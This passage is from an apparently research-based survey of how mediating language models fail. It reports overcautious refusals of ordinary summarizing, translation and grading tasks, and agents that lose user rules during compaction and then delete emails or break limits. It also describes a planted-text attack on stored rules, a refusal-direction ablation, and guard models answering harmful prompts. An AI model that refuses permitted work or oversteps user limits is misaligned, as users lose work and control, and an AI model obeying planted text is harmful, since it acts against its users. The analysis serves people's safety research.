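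Compaction reduced compliance with company-specific rules much more than with general safety norms. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules such as spending limits or a required language, but by only 6 points for rules against actions such as deleting a production database or revealing a customer's social security number. Models often refuse those actions because of their training, so they need the written rule less. A developer who tested only for obviously dangerous actions would miss most of the problem.

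Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows how often the agent broke company-specific rules, with 15 sessions per combination.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good record came mainly from its own summaries. When it worked from a summary by DeepSeek or Claude, it broke the rules in more than half of the sessions. A company that switches to a cheaper summarizer could therefore make its agent less safe without changing the agent itself.

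These experiments were deliberately severe. Chen used tight word limits for the summaries, and relaxing the limit from 15 words to 300 raised the survival rate of rules from 23% to 88%. The histories were also short, at several thousand tokens. However, most long sessions are compacted more than once, and violations reached 78% after four rounds.

### Lost rules and unchanged scores

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied stronger models on jobs lasting hours. In one benchmark, the agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The prompt forbids the agent to copy the original, use the internet, or submit work derived from the original. On average, 0.92 of these three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. The summarization prompt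 had asked the model to include constraints that should persist.

| Model | Rules missing per summary, out of three | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |

The recurrence predicts an increase like this, but differences between the models probably exaggerate it. At the lowest compaction threshold, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average and Claude about five times. The averages for late compactions therefore come mostly from the models that lose the most rules.

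The team also examined 44 real Claude Code sessions in which people had given agents 269 constraints. The next summary preserved 81% of them, far more than in the tests by Wang and colleagues. Over a third of the constraints were feature requests, and only 6.2% of these were missing, compared with 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of limits on what the agent could change or do. With a second judge model, the overall loss rate was higher (24.5% instead of 19%), but the broad pattern was the same.

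Task scores showed little of this. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or 380,000. With early compaction, the older GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on one of the three benchmarks. Salle and colleagues attribute the stable scores to the agents saving their work to disk. After compaction, an agent can reread its code and continue, but the rules were only in the conversation.

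In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found larger losses when less of the work was on disk. They selected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, interrupted a successful run of each, and had a model compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The agent then had to finish from the summary. Across twelve summarizing models, it succeeded 56.7% of the time on average, and 68.5% with the best, Claude Opus 5.

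In web research, where the findings exist only in the history, success fell from 53% when the interruption came early to 35% when it came late. In coding, success rose from 64% to 86%. Agents that received neither history nor summary still finished 72% of the coding tasks that were interrupted late, by working from the saved files. Compaction may not have caused every failure, since an agent that solves a task three times can fail on the fourth attempt. The agent was also limited to the number of actions the original run had left, so rereading files used up its allowance, whereas the agents in the study by Salle and colleagues had hours to work.

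Agents don't always break a rule that a summary has dropped. In the program-rebuilding task, Salle and colleagues found that agents broke a rule before the next compaction in 0.6% of cases where the summary had dropped it and 0.3% where it had kept it. Among constraints that became relevant again in the real coding sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 that had been dropped and 26 of the 137 that had been kept. Both differences could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule before any compaction in 10 of its 12 runs with violations.

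These low rates are compatible with the 38% in *Governance Decay*, because there the user always went on to request the forbidden action. In ordinary work, a violation happens only if the summary omits the rule and the agent then has an occasion to break it and does so. This may be rare in any one session, but when the rule is "ask before deleting", a single violation can cause serious harm.

### Storing rules separately

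The most direct remedy is to preserve the user's rules without relying on the summarizer. In Chen's version, the software copies the rules word for word into a protected block and adds the block back after every compaction. This reduced violations to 0% for all seven models and took about 47 tokens. The agents completed 99% of permitted actions, such as emailing someone inside the company, so the fix didn't make them overcautious.

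A person or a program first has to recognize the rules. Wang and colleagues use a small model that reads each user message as it arrives and adds any lasting constraint to a list, which the software attaches to every summary. This preserved 90 to 95% of the constraints, and the agent model chose the compliant answer 93 to 96% of the time. Changing only the compaction prompt, by adding a sentence that asked for every lasting constraint, worked less well. On the chat histories, it raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for one summarizer and from 3.3% to 37.6% for another.

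The test was easier than many real conversations because the constraints began with "For the rest of this session", which people often leave unsaid. The small model did worst on rules about which actions the agent may take, the kind that matters for an inbox, though it still caught 88% of them. The design only adds rules to the list, so a rule the user later withdraws could remain in force.

Storing a rule also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. In 13 sessions of the inbox experiment, the agent deleted emails after the user had repeated the rule. In Chen's tests, an attack using planted text raised violations of protected rules from 0% to 17%, and labelling the rules more clearly reduced this only to 10%. Software can directly enforce rules that a program can check. The deletion tool in the inbox experiment didn't itself require the user to confirm each deletion. If it had,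 the emails would have been safe whatever the summary contained. A program can't as easily enforce an instruction like "keep the design simple", so the agent still has to remember it.

### Checking the summary

Summaries can also contain instructions that nobody gave. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send a friend film titles "as per their request". The summary listed the next step as sending the film list, and the agent sent every title, including ones the friend had not asked for. OpenClaw's summaries have a section for unfinished tasks, and up to 68% of the entries there had no basis in the results the agent had received or in the previous summary. The researchers traced 35 failed runs and found that 29 failed when the agent carried out a particular entry in the summary.

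In their remedy, a second model checks each entry against those two sources and deletes the unsupported ones. This raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9%. But the checker only deletes, so it cannot restore a missing prohibition.

*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) attributes about 90% of compaction failures in its tests to omissions. Comparing a summary with the full history always reveals omissions, but it is hard to know which ones matter. In *Slipstream*, the agent keeps working from the full history while another process writes the summary. A judge model then checks whether the summary contains what the agent relied on in the steps it took meanwhile, and the system repairs the summary if it doesn't. Accuracy rose in every configuration, by up to 8.8 percentage points (from 22.0% to 30.8% on a coding benchmark), and the agents finished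 sooner because they didn't wait for the summary.

The method works best for information the agent needs soon. On average, the agent took only two to four steps while the summary was being written. If the agent deleted nothing in those steps, the judge would have no basis for detecting that a rule about deletion was missing.

### Removing text instead of rewriting it

Another option is to delete parts of the history and leave the rest unchanged. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a coding experiment in which replacing old tool results with placeholders solved as many tasks as summarizing did, at lower cost. The paper suggests that rewriting loses constraints more than shortening does. The experiment is weak evidence for this because, as Salle and colleagues point out, both methods kept the original task prompt, so neither could lose the rules in it.

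Deleting old turns can lose rules as thoroughly as summarizing does, because either can remove the user's own words from the history. When Wang and colleagues kept only the five most recent turns, almost no rule from the first message survived. In Chen's comparison, keeping only recent text led to violations in 38% of sessions, compared with 26% for summarizing. There were no violations when the method also kept the oldest turn, which contained the policy.

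*Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026) describes a method that never deletes user messages. The agent labels each stretch of its work as exploration or action and records which explorations each action depended on. When space runs short, a fixed procedure first removes old actions, whose results are already on disk, and keeps the explorations that the remaining actions depend on. The agent worked through 89 tasks in one session of 80 million tokens and solved 68.25% of them, compared with 68.40% when each task had its own session.

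That is a good result for such a long session, but the 89 tasks were independent, so forgetting an earlier one did no harm. The researchers did not measure whether the agent still followed old instructions. The method also depends on the agent labelling its work correctly, and user messages take up more space as the conversation grows.

Salle and colleagues compared five compaction strategies on long tasks, and none consistently beat the default of having the agent's own model write a summary. The alternatives included clearing old tool results, deleting old reasoning before summarizing, and using a smaller model to summarize. Some lowered certain models' scores by up to 20 points. Saving the full history to a file didn't help, even though the summary gave the file's location. An agent that has lost a rule may have no reason to search the file for it. The comparison measured task scores,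 which barely reflect lost rules, and did not test storing the rules separately.

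## Distortion when text is rewritten again and again

When an agent summarizes its own summaries, or several models handle a text in turn, each new version is based on the previous one, not the original. For example, one model might summarize a German customer's complaint, a second translate the summary into English, and a third shorten the translation for a manager's weekly report. Even if each step is nearly accurate, the small errors can add up and give the manager the wrong idea of the complaint.

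### How small losses add up

Suppose each pass keeps a share r of the facts it receives. Suppose also that the losses are independent, so that every remaining fact runs the same risk on every pass. After n passes, the expected share of the original facts is:

share remaining = rⁿ

If each pass keeps 98%, ten passes keep 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%.

| Facts kept per pass | After 5 passes | After 10 | After 20 | After 50 |
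|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 67% | 36% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |

In current products, even a single pass often introduces an error. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) rated news summaries from three browsers with built-in AI. Most summaries were largely accurate, but only 12% of Chrome's, 25% of Edge's and 42% of Comet's were fully accurate. These figures can't be used in the formula, because even one small mistake among fifty facts keeps a summary from being counted as fully accurate.

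*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) derives the same kind of decay for a chain of agents that relay a single vote. It concludes that a chain helps only when its agents add new evidence, for example by searching for information or verifying a claim, which a translator or summarizer normally doesn't do. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) treats repeated rewriting as a Markov chain, in which each version depends only on the one before it. A dropped fact, like an instruction lost in compaction, therefore rarely comes back.

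### Why real chains depart from the formula

Some facts are more fragile than others, and a model tends to make the same kinds of mistakes on every pass. Suppose half the facts in a text are safe and the other half each have a 4% chance of disappearing on any pass. The first pass loses 2% of the facts on average. A constant 2% loss per pass would leave 13% of them after 100 passes, but in this case about 51% remain. Losses slow down because most of the fragile facts disappear in the early passes.

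Other errors push the text in one direction and do more harm than the formula suggests. If each pass moves a text's tone one small step at random, towards positive or negative, the changes mostly cancel, and after 100 passes the tone is typically about ten steps from where it began. If every step is towards positive, it is 100 steps away. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes a one-way change in software that condenses what users say into a chatbot's long-term memory. The software rewrites tentative remarks as confident facts. A guess that Alice might have access to a file could become a record that she has it, and a model that later reads the record would have no indication that it began as a guess.

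In models of iterated learning, each learner sees only the previous learner's output. According to *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), these models predict that a chain of learners drifts away from the evidence and towards what the learners already expect. Repeated rewriting should therefore put unusual details at more risk than ordinary ones, and the unusual details are often the reason someone wrote the text.

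### The telephone game with language models

Since the 1930s, psychologists have passed stories along chains of people to see what survives. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) replaced the people with language models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, which are weak by current standards. Each chain began with a human-written text and ran for 50 steps. Every step in a chain used the same instruction, which told the model to rephrase the previous text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. The team used 20 starting texts and ran each chain five times.

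Software measured four properties of every text: toxicity (how likely it was to be rude or disrespectful), positivity, difficulty (roughly the years of schooling a reader would need) and length. For each property, the team then fitted a line relating its value at the end of the chain to its value at the start:

final value = I + s × initial value

If s is close to 0, chains end near the same value wherever they start. The researchers call this value an attractor. It equals I / (1 − s), the point at which the final and initial values are the same. For example, with invented values of 600 characters for I and 0.25 for s, a text of 400 characters grows to 700, one of 2,000 shrinks to 1,100, and the attractor is 800.

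Perez and colleagues found that texts late in the chain often differed significantly from those after one step, so a developer who tests a single rewrite may miss the drift. Toxicity had stronger attractors than length did. Open-ended instructions also produced stronger attraction than restrictive ones, which is mildly reassuring for summarization and translation, where the instructions usually say to preserve the meaning. But none of the four metrics measures factual accuracy, so a text could keep its tone and length while every name and number in it changed.

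In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested whether facts survive repeated translation. They had small open models translate English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back 100 times. The texts were 150 news articles, 150 book summaries and 150 film scripts. After each round, they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check the individual claims in the new English version against the original.

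One news item concerned a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off the vehicle on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, translated it through Thai:

| Round | What the English version reported |
|---|---|
| 2 | A lorry driver was fined after a slab fell and caused up to £50,000 of damage to a car |
| 10 | A bus was fined $50,000 after a large rock came off it and forced cars off the road |
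| 50 | A bus received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it and caused an explosion |
| 100 | A small car received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it and caused an explosion |

The number 50,000 remained in the text through all 100 rounds, but its meaning changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation. A program that checked only whether the numbers were still there would have missed this. Earlier errors also led to later ones. Once the story was about compensation, the vehicle had to be a victim, and the driver's offence never returned.

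The damage depended heavily on the language. Across both models and all three kinds of text, factual accuracy fell 2.5 to 5.5 times as fast through Thai as through French. These estimates are imprecise, with standard errors about half their size, but Thai was the worst of the six languages in every comparison. Languages written in the Latin alphabet generally did better, and the researchers also cite the amount of each language in the models' training data as a factor.

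Mixing models didn't reliably help. When Mohamed and colleagues picked one of two models at random for each translation, the French results were slightly worse than with either model alone. Through Thai, the mixed chain did better than the weaker model and worse than the stronger one. Lowering the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words less random, and using a prompt that gave the model less freedom to depart from the text both reduced the losses, but neither stopped the distortion completely.

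### Results with newer models

More recent work varies the task and the strength of the models. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) points out that most earlier chain studies used translation or social content rather than tasks whose facts a program can check. It also cites an analysis in which accuracy collapsed within five stages of delegated work.

A capable model can lose accuracy after one handoff if a weaker model does the reading. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) compares agents that consult a document store directly with agents that rely on a sub-agent's summary of it. The table shows how often the agents that relied on summaries failed.

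| System | Sub-agent as strong as the main agent | Weaker sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0 of 180 | 20 of 180 (11%) |
| Codex | 1 of 180 | 44 of 180 (24%) |
| The researchers' own test system | 11 of 540 (2%) | 553 of 900 (61%) |

So delegation itself was not the main problem. In the researchers' own system, failures also rose steadily as the sub-agent got weaker relative to the main agent. The study did not control what the sub-agents left out, so it can't show which omissions caused the failures.

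Newer models also distort more when they have more freedom. In *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (2026), models either summarized news articles or retold them in the voice of an assigned narrator. The stories misrepresented who was accountable for the event six to seven times as often as the summaries did. This comparison excludes the one-third of departures that a judge model attributed to the narrator's point of view.

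### Twenty edits to the same document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on repeated editing. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 test cases from 52 kinds of professional work, including accounting, genealogy, crystallography, music notation and recipes. Each case has a real document found online, 5 to 10 possible editing tasks, and some related files that the tasks don't need.

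Checking thousands of edits by hand would be impractical, so the researchers used pairs of instructions that undo each other. In one pair, the model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then in a new session merges them back into one ledger in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, the result matches the original. Ten of these round trips make 20 edits. In every session, the model has only the current files and one instruction, so its position is much like that of a mediating model that receives another model's text.

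Each kind of document has its own program, which scores how closely the rewritten version matches the original, from 0 to 100%. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it considerably.

The team tested 19 models. The last column of the table below applies the formula from the start of this section, assuming that every round trip loses the same share as the first. The figures in that column are not from the paper.

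| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | After 20, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | under 0.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 41% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 72% |

After 20 edits, the three best models had damaged about 25% of the content on average, and all 19 models averaged about 50%. Every model in the table did better than the formula predicts, as expected if some documents are much more fragile than others. Later rounds also repeated earlier ones, because most cases had fewer than ten tasks. The losses slowed but didn't stop, and GPT-5.4 was down to 58.7% after 100 edits.

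A model's early score was a poor predictor of its later one. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20. The averages also hide a pattern of sudden losses. Most documents come through several round trips nearly intact and then lose 10 to 30 points or more in one, rather than getting slightly worse with each edit. Laban and colleagues call a drop of at least 10 points a critical failure and attribute about 80% of all the damage to such drops. Within 20 edits, a critical failure occurred in 38% of the runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 50% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 55% with GPT-5.4. Even a careful check of the first few edits may therefore miss serious damage that occurs later.

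Scores depended heavily on the type of document. The researchers consider a model ready for delegated work in a domain if it scores at least 98% after 20 edits. For Python code, 17 of the 19 models met this standard. Python was the only domain in which most models did, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro met it in only 11 of the 52 domains. Models generally did worse on ordinary prose and specialized formats, and on edits that reorganized the whole document.

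Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors. Those errors may be harder to notice, since a reader who counts the entries in a ledger won't see that an amount has changed. A second model is also an unreliable check. When GPT-5.4 rated how well damaged documents matched the originals, its ratings explained less than 25% of the variation in the program's scores among documents of about the right length. Model judges tended to be too generous because the damaged text looked so much like the original.

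### Tools, length and clutter

Laban and colleagues found that four GPT models all did worse when given tools for reading files, writing files and running code, even though a model that can search and replace text doesn't have to write out the whole document again. After 20 edits, the models scored about 6 points lower on average with tools than without. GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%.

The models mostly used the tools to rewrite files themselves instead of running code to edit them. GPT-4.1 made only 10% of its edits by running code, and GPT-5.4 made 45%. They also had to process two to five times as much text, which itself causes errors. The tool system was basic, so the result doesn't show that a well-designed editing agent would fail in the same way. The tasks also excluded jobs that a short program could do alone, such as sorting a spreadsheet, where tools would have helped most.

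Longer documents and irrelevant files increased the distortion, and their effect grew with the number of edits. After 20 edits by GPT-5.4, documents of about 1,000 tokens scored 91% and those of 10,000 tokens scored 60%. Removing the irrelevant files raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two edits and by 6.3 points after 20.

### What a round trip cannot show

A model can score well on a round trip even when one of its edits was bad. Suppose it splits the ledger and puts half the expenses in the wrong files. When it merges the files by date, the mistake disappears and the ledger gets a perfect score, although the accountant who asked for the split would have received useless files. Laban and colleagues say that the score measures how well content survives a cycle of edits, not the quality of any single edit.

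GPT-5.4 classified 12,409 individual edits as a check on whether models were avoiding the work. It judged that the models had attempted at least part of the task in 93.8% of the edits, but only part of it in 16.7%. Partial edits are probably easier to undo, so the published scores may be slightly too high as a measure of the full tasks.

A low score is also ambiguous, because the error could have occurred in either half of the round trip. A model might split the ledger perfectly and fail only when merging it, a step the accountant may never have wanted.

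The method also requires edits that can be undone. This rules out summarizing, cutting material and most rewriting for style, so the results do not measure the error rate of a summarizer or a model that softens the tone of a message. Users often review the work and ask for corrections in practice, but the test did not include this step. On the other hand, the documents were shorter than many real ones, which probably made the task easier. Models are also improving quickly at this task. The GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 versions in the test are 16 months apart, and newer models such as Claude Fable 5 came out after the study.

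### Whether readers notice

Companies often rely on a person to catch a model's mistakes, but experiments on memory suggest that a faulty summary can mislead even people who know the original.

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, first tested how well AI systems summarize a short video of a car hitting a pedestrian. The clips last 25 seconds and show little else, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), yet 19 of the 20 summaries failed to mention the collision. The systems were summarizing video rather than another model's text. Models may be much worse at following video than at reading, so the omission rate is weak evidence about summaries of documents.

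The team then showed the video to about 330 people. A day or two later, the participants read either an accurate or a misleading summary and took a memory test. Of those who read the accurate summary, 83.6% correctly recalled a key detail of the video, compared with 44.8% of those who read the misleading one. The effect was about the same whether or not people thought an AI had written the summary. The type of source matters less here because people read the misleading account as text, as they would a mediating model's output.

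An experiment with a written source found a similar effect. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and tested how an AI-generated police report affected their memory of it. Errors in the report distorted both what people remembered and how they perceived the incident. The researchers also tested two safeguards, including having people actively review the report, but explain in *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026) that both gave only partial protection.

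Summaries can also influence readers who have no memory of the original material. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes a study in which chatbots changed the sentiment of real product reviews in 26.5% of cases. Among 70 participants, those who read the chatbots' summaries were more willing to buy the products than those who read the original reviews. The researchers chose strongly positive or negative reviews, so milder ones might give a different result.

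Distrusting AI summaries may not protect readers from their influence. Participants in *First Impressions* (2026) ranked AI summaries below user reviews and sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. Even so, the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as they said it was. The researchers doubt that warnings meant to make people more sceptical would help, because these readers were already sceptical and didn't realize the summary had affected their judgment.

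## Mediating models that refuse or answer instead of processing

Sometimes a mediating model responds to the text instead of processing it. A summarizer that receives a news story about a shooting may reply that it can't help with violent content. A guard model may answer a dangerous question that it should only have labelled.

Refusing the text and answering it have the same cause. Most mediating models are chat models that a developer has given a narrow job. Their makers trained them to refuse harmful requests and help with others, and that training still affects them when the instruction is "summarize this". When the text under review contains a threat or a question, the model may react as though the user had written it.

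### Refusal inside the model

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They recorded its activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading a prompt. They then subtracted the average for harmless requests it had answered from the average for harmful requests it had refused. The difference gives a direction r (a vector of length 1) that is associated with refusing. Removing it from an activation h gives:

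h′ = h − (h · r) r

With this direction removed, the model refused 20% of harmful requests instead of 65%. Mistaken refusals of harmless tasks, such as translating an alarming sentence, fell less, from 55% to 25%. A method that adjusts the activations separately for each task ended the mistaken refusals, but it also cut refusals of harmful requests to 30%.

The activations for a wrongly refused translation were close to those for an ordinary translation and far from those for a refused harmful request. The model seems to have represented the request as a translation and refused anyway. The two kinds of refusal were harder to tell apart in the two other small models tested.

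### Apple's on-device model

Apple's Foundation Models framework gives app developers access to the language model built into iPhones and Macs. Its guardrails are filters that stop a request with an error. In 2025, a developer complained in the forum thread *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?* that the guardrails rejected mainstream political news and any article about a death. Apple then added a relaxed setting for apps that transform existing text.

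*Model w/ Guardrails Disabled Still Frequently Refuses to Summarize Text* describes a news app in which disabling the guardrails stopped the errors, but the model still often declined to summarize articles and explained why in ordinary prose. It called a story about a politician's possible influence over the Federal Reserve board unsafe, and rejected another article as "biased and opinionated", although the developer had asked for a neutral summary. It also declined to summarize some rumours about Apple products. These refusals were harder to handle than errors because the app received them as if they were summaries.

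Apple's engineer replied that an app can catch refusals only with guided generation, in which the model fills in a fixed data structure instead of writing free text. In free text, software can't always tell a refusal from an answer. The engineer also warned that the model's stated reasons may not be accurate.

But the relaxed setting doesn't apply to guided generation, as a developer points out in *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?* An app can therefore have relaxed guardrails or detectable refusals, but not both. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, the guardrails block a question about the snooker player Judd Trump, presumably because of his surname. The relaxed setting solves the problem only for plain text.

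Later updates have not consistently reduced refusals. Developers in *26.4 Foundation Model rejects most topics* report that an iPhone software update made the model reject subjects it had previously accepted. A thread titled *Foundation Models* reports the same of health and journaling prompts in a test version of iOS 27. People post in such threads because something has gone wrong, so the posts can't be used to estimate how often the model refuses. They do show that a supplier's update can stop a mediating model from doing its task even when the app's code has not changed.

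### How often models refuse harmless tasks

Maskey and colleagues measured refusals of harmless tasks on texts that included alarming but safe phrases.

| Task given to Llama-3.1-8B | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Translate the text | 36.7% |
| Label its sentiment | 27.7% |
| List its keywords | 24.0% |
| Label each word's part of speech | 1.6% |
| Shuffle its words | 0.5% |

The first two rates come from fewer than 50 prompts each. Tasks that depend on the text's meaning generally drew more refusals than mechanical tasks. Answering questions about a supplied text drew none, but that task used different material.

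Rewriting abusive text is a more direct test, because the material is offensive by design. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models, mostly small and now old, to remove the toxicity from hate speech while preserving its meaning. The models refused 2.7% to 32.5% of the texts, depending on the model and data set. These figures include replies that completed the rewrite but added a moral lecture, so outright refusals were rarer.

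The models were more likely to refuse texts that were more toxic, and refusal rates also varied by subject. The share of texts that mentioned nationality was 1.63 times as high among the refusals as in the data overall. A service that relied on such a model to clean up abuse would therefore do worst on some of the most hateful messages and on those aimed at particular groups. Translating the text into Chinese, rewriting it in Chinese and translating it back cut refusals from 11.8% to 1.1%, but each extra translation can change the meaning.

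Other evidence suggests that models often process harmful text without objecting. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to perform nine ordinary tasks on 1,357 harmful texts. In translation, about 51% of the outputs were harmful. The choice of model mattered a lot. Averaged over all nine tasks, the share of harmful outputs was about 2% for Llama 3 and 44% for Qwen3. The other outputs were not necessarily refusals, since a brief summary can leave out the dangerous details.

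Chu and colleagues consider this compliance a fault, noting that a professional code of ethics requires human translators to turn down material such as weapons instructions. The rule is reasonable for a public translation service, but it would defeat the purpose of a moderation tool, which has to process such material. A general chat model cannot reliably detect which of the two it is part of.

### Judges that decline to grade

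Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, a project mainly about safety, used Claude to grade six Portuguese-language models' answers to six safety questions. Claude refused to grade any model's answer to two of the questions, and the program averaged the remaining four scores without reporting that two were missing. When the team searched its records, it found the same refusals in eight earlier result files, so those scores were also averages of four questions.

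Refusals can also be common on ordinary scientific text. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, asked 25 judge models which of two passages about COVID-19 better matched a query. One Claude Sonnet model refused 24.7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1%, while the other 23 judges had no recorded refusals. Another 22.4% of the Sonnet model's replies contained no readable verdict, so nearly half of its calls produced nothing usable. *JudgeSense* counted a refusal only when the provider's service flagged it. A refusal written in ordinary prose would have counted as an unreadable reply, so some of the other 23 judges may also have refused.

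A flagged refusal may come from the provider's safety filter rather than from the judge itself. In that case, a developer who adds a mediating model also adds that filter, and rewriting the judge's instructions may not help.

Missing grades also bias results because the judge skips particular subjects. Maskey and colleagues checked their refusal labels with a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, which agreed with the first on 95.2% of the cases it graded. Some of Sonnet 5's judgments failed for safety reasons, so the agreement rate excludes those cases, which may have been the hardest.

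### Guard models that answer the request

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, instructed ten open guard models to classify 1,445 prompts (935 harmful and 510 harmless), once each. Two of the guards sometimes replied to a harmful prompt as a chatbot would, a failure Young calls "helpful mode". This happened in 13.6% of responses from NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B and 11.1% of those from IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B.

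Young suggests that developers built these guards from general assistants, and that some prompts made the guards revert to answering. This explanation is plausible but untested. The share of Nemotron's outputs with no readable verdict also varied from 13 to 21% across seven versions of Young's instructions.

The rates are approximate because software identified the failures by looking for long, conversational replies, and Young checked only a sample by hand. The replies reportedly included complete disinformation articles, but the test cut every output off at 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, so the articles must have been short.

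Young argues that the failure turns a defence into a source of harmful text, which would be true if a product displayed the guard's output or let users query the guard directly. In most products, only a program reads the output, looking for a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". The user would never see the guard's answer, and the harm would depend on what the program did when it found no verdict.

### When the program gets no verdict

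Suppose a filter screens 10,000 items, of which 400 are harmful. It refuses to judge 200 of the 10,000, or 2%. Because harmful text triggers refusals, 160 of those 200 are harmful and 40 are harmless. Among the items it does judge, the filter misses 5% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones.

The filter judges 240 harmful items and misses 12. If the program fails open, the 160 refused items also get through, so 172 of the 400 harmful items reach the user. The false negative rate is 43%, although the filter's rate on the items it judged is only 5%. If r is the share of harmful items that the filter refuses to judge, the effective rates are:

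fail open: FNR_eff = r + (1 − r) × FNR

fail closed: FNR_eff = (1 − r) × FNR

The table compares this case with one in which the 200 refusals fall evenly on all items.

| Refusals | Program's response | Harmful items let through | Effective FNR | Harmless items blocked | Effective FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on harmful items | Fails open | 172 | 43% | 96 | 1.0% |
| Mostly on harmful items | Fails closed | 12 | 3% | 136 | 1.4% |
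| Spread evenly | Fails open | 28 | 6.9% | 94 | 1.0% |
| Spread evenly | Fails closed | 20 | 4.9% | 286 | 3.0% |

When the mediating model refuses mostly harmful items, a refusal is good evidence of harm, so failing closed blocks few harmless items. It blocks more of them when the model refuses for unrelated reasons. An evaluation that leaves out refused items, as the Portuguese one did, would show a false negative rate of about 5% in all four cases. Failing open also lets anyone who can deliberately provoke a refusal get harmful content past the mediating model.

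In *Improved Guardrails Error Handling*, a developer of one sec, an app that helps people use social media less, explains that the app asks Apple's model whether a user seems to be in deep distress and, if so, shows a banner with crisis support. The guardrails often block the request, so the app gets no verdict and can't show the banner to users who may need it.

In *PolicyGuard*, Park, Kim and Shim (2026) describe a filter that reads a developer's prompt before it reaches a coding agent, to keep passwords and company secrets from leaking. The filter blocks the prompt if its classifier takes longer than ten seconds, returns an error or gives an unreadable or unknown verdict. Park and colleagues reason that a leak is permanent, while a wrongly blocked prompt is only an inconvenience.

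In their tests, the main classifier returned valid output for only 89.9% of the 927 prompts. The researchers used a less strict program to recover verdicts from the rest, and reported a false positive rate of 3.0%. If the system had instead blocked every invalid output, and these were spread evenly across the prompts, the rate would have been about 13%.

Blocking all of a robot's actions can be dangerous. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, rejects ordinary actions when its checker fails but still permits a few emergency actions, such as stopping or releasing a dangerous grip. Its designers warn against letting the robot carry out the model's original command just because the checker has crashed.

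When a model that rewrites text refuses, the program calling it may treat the refusal as the finished text. A summarizer's refusal could then replace an agent's whole working history. If the program instead uses the original text when a redactor refuses, it exposes the details that the redactor should have removed.

### Remedies

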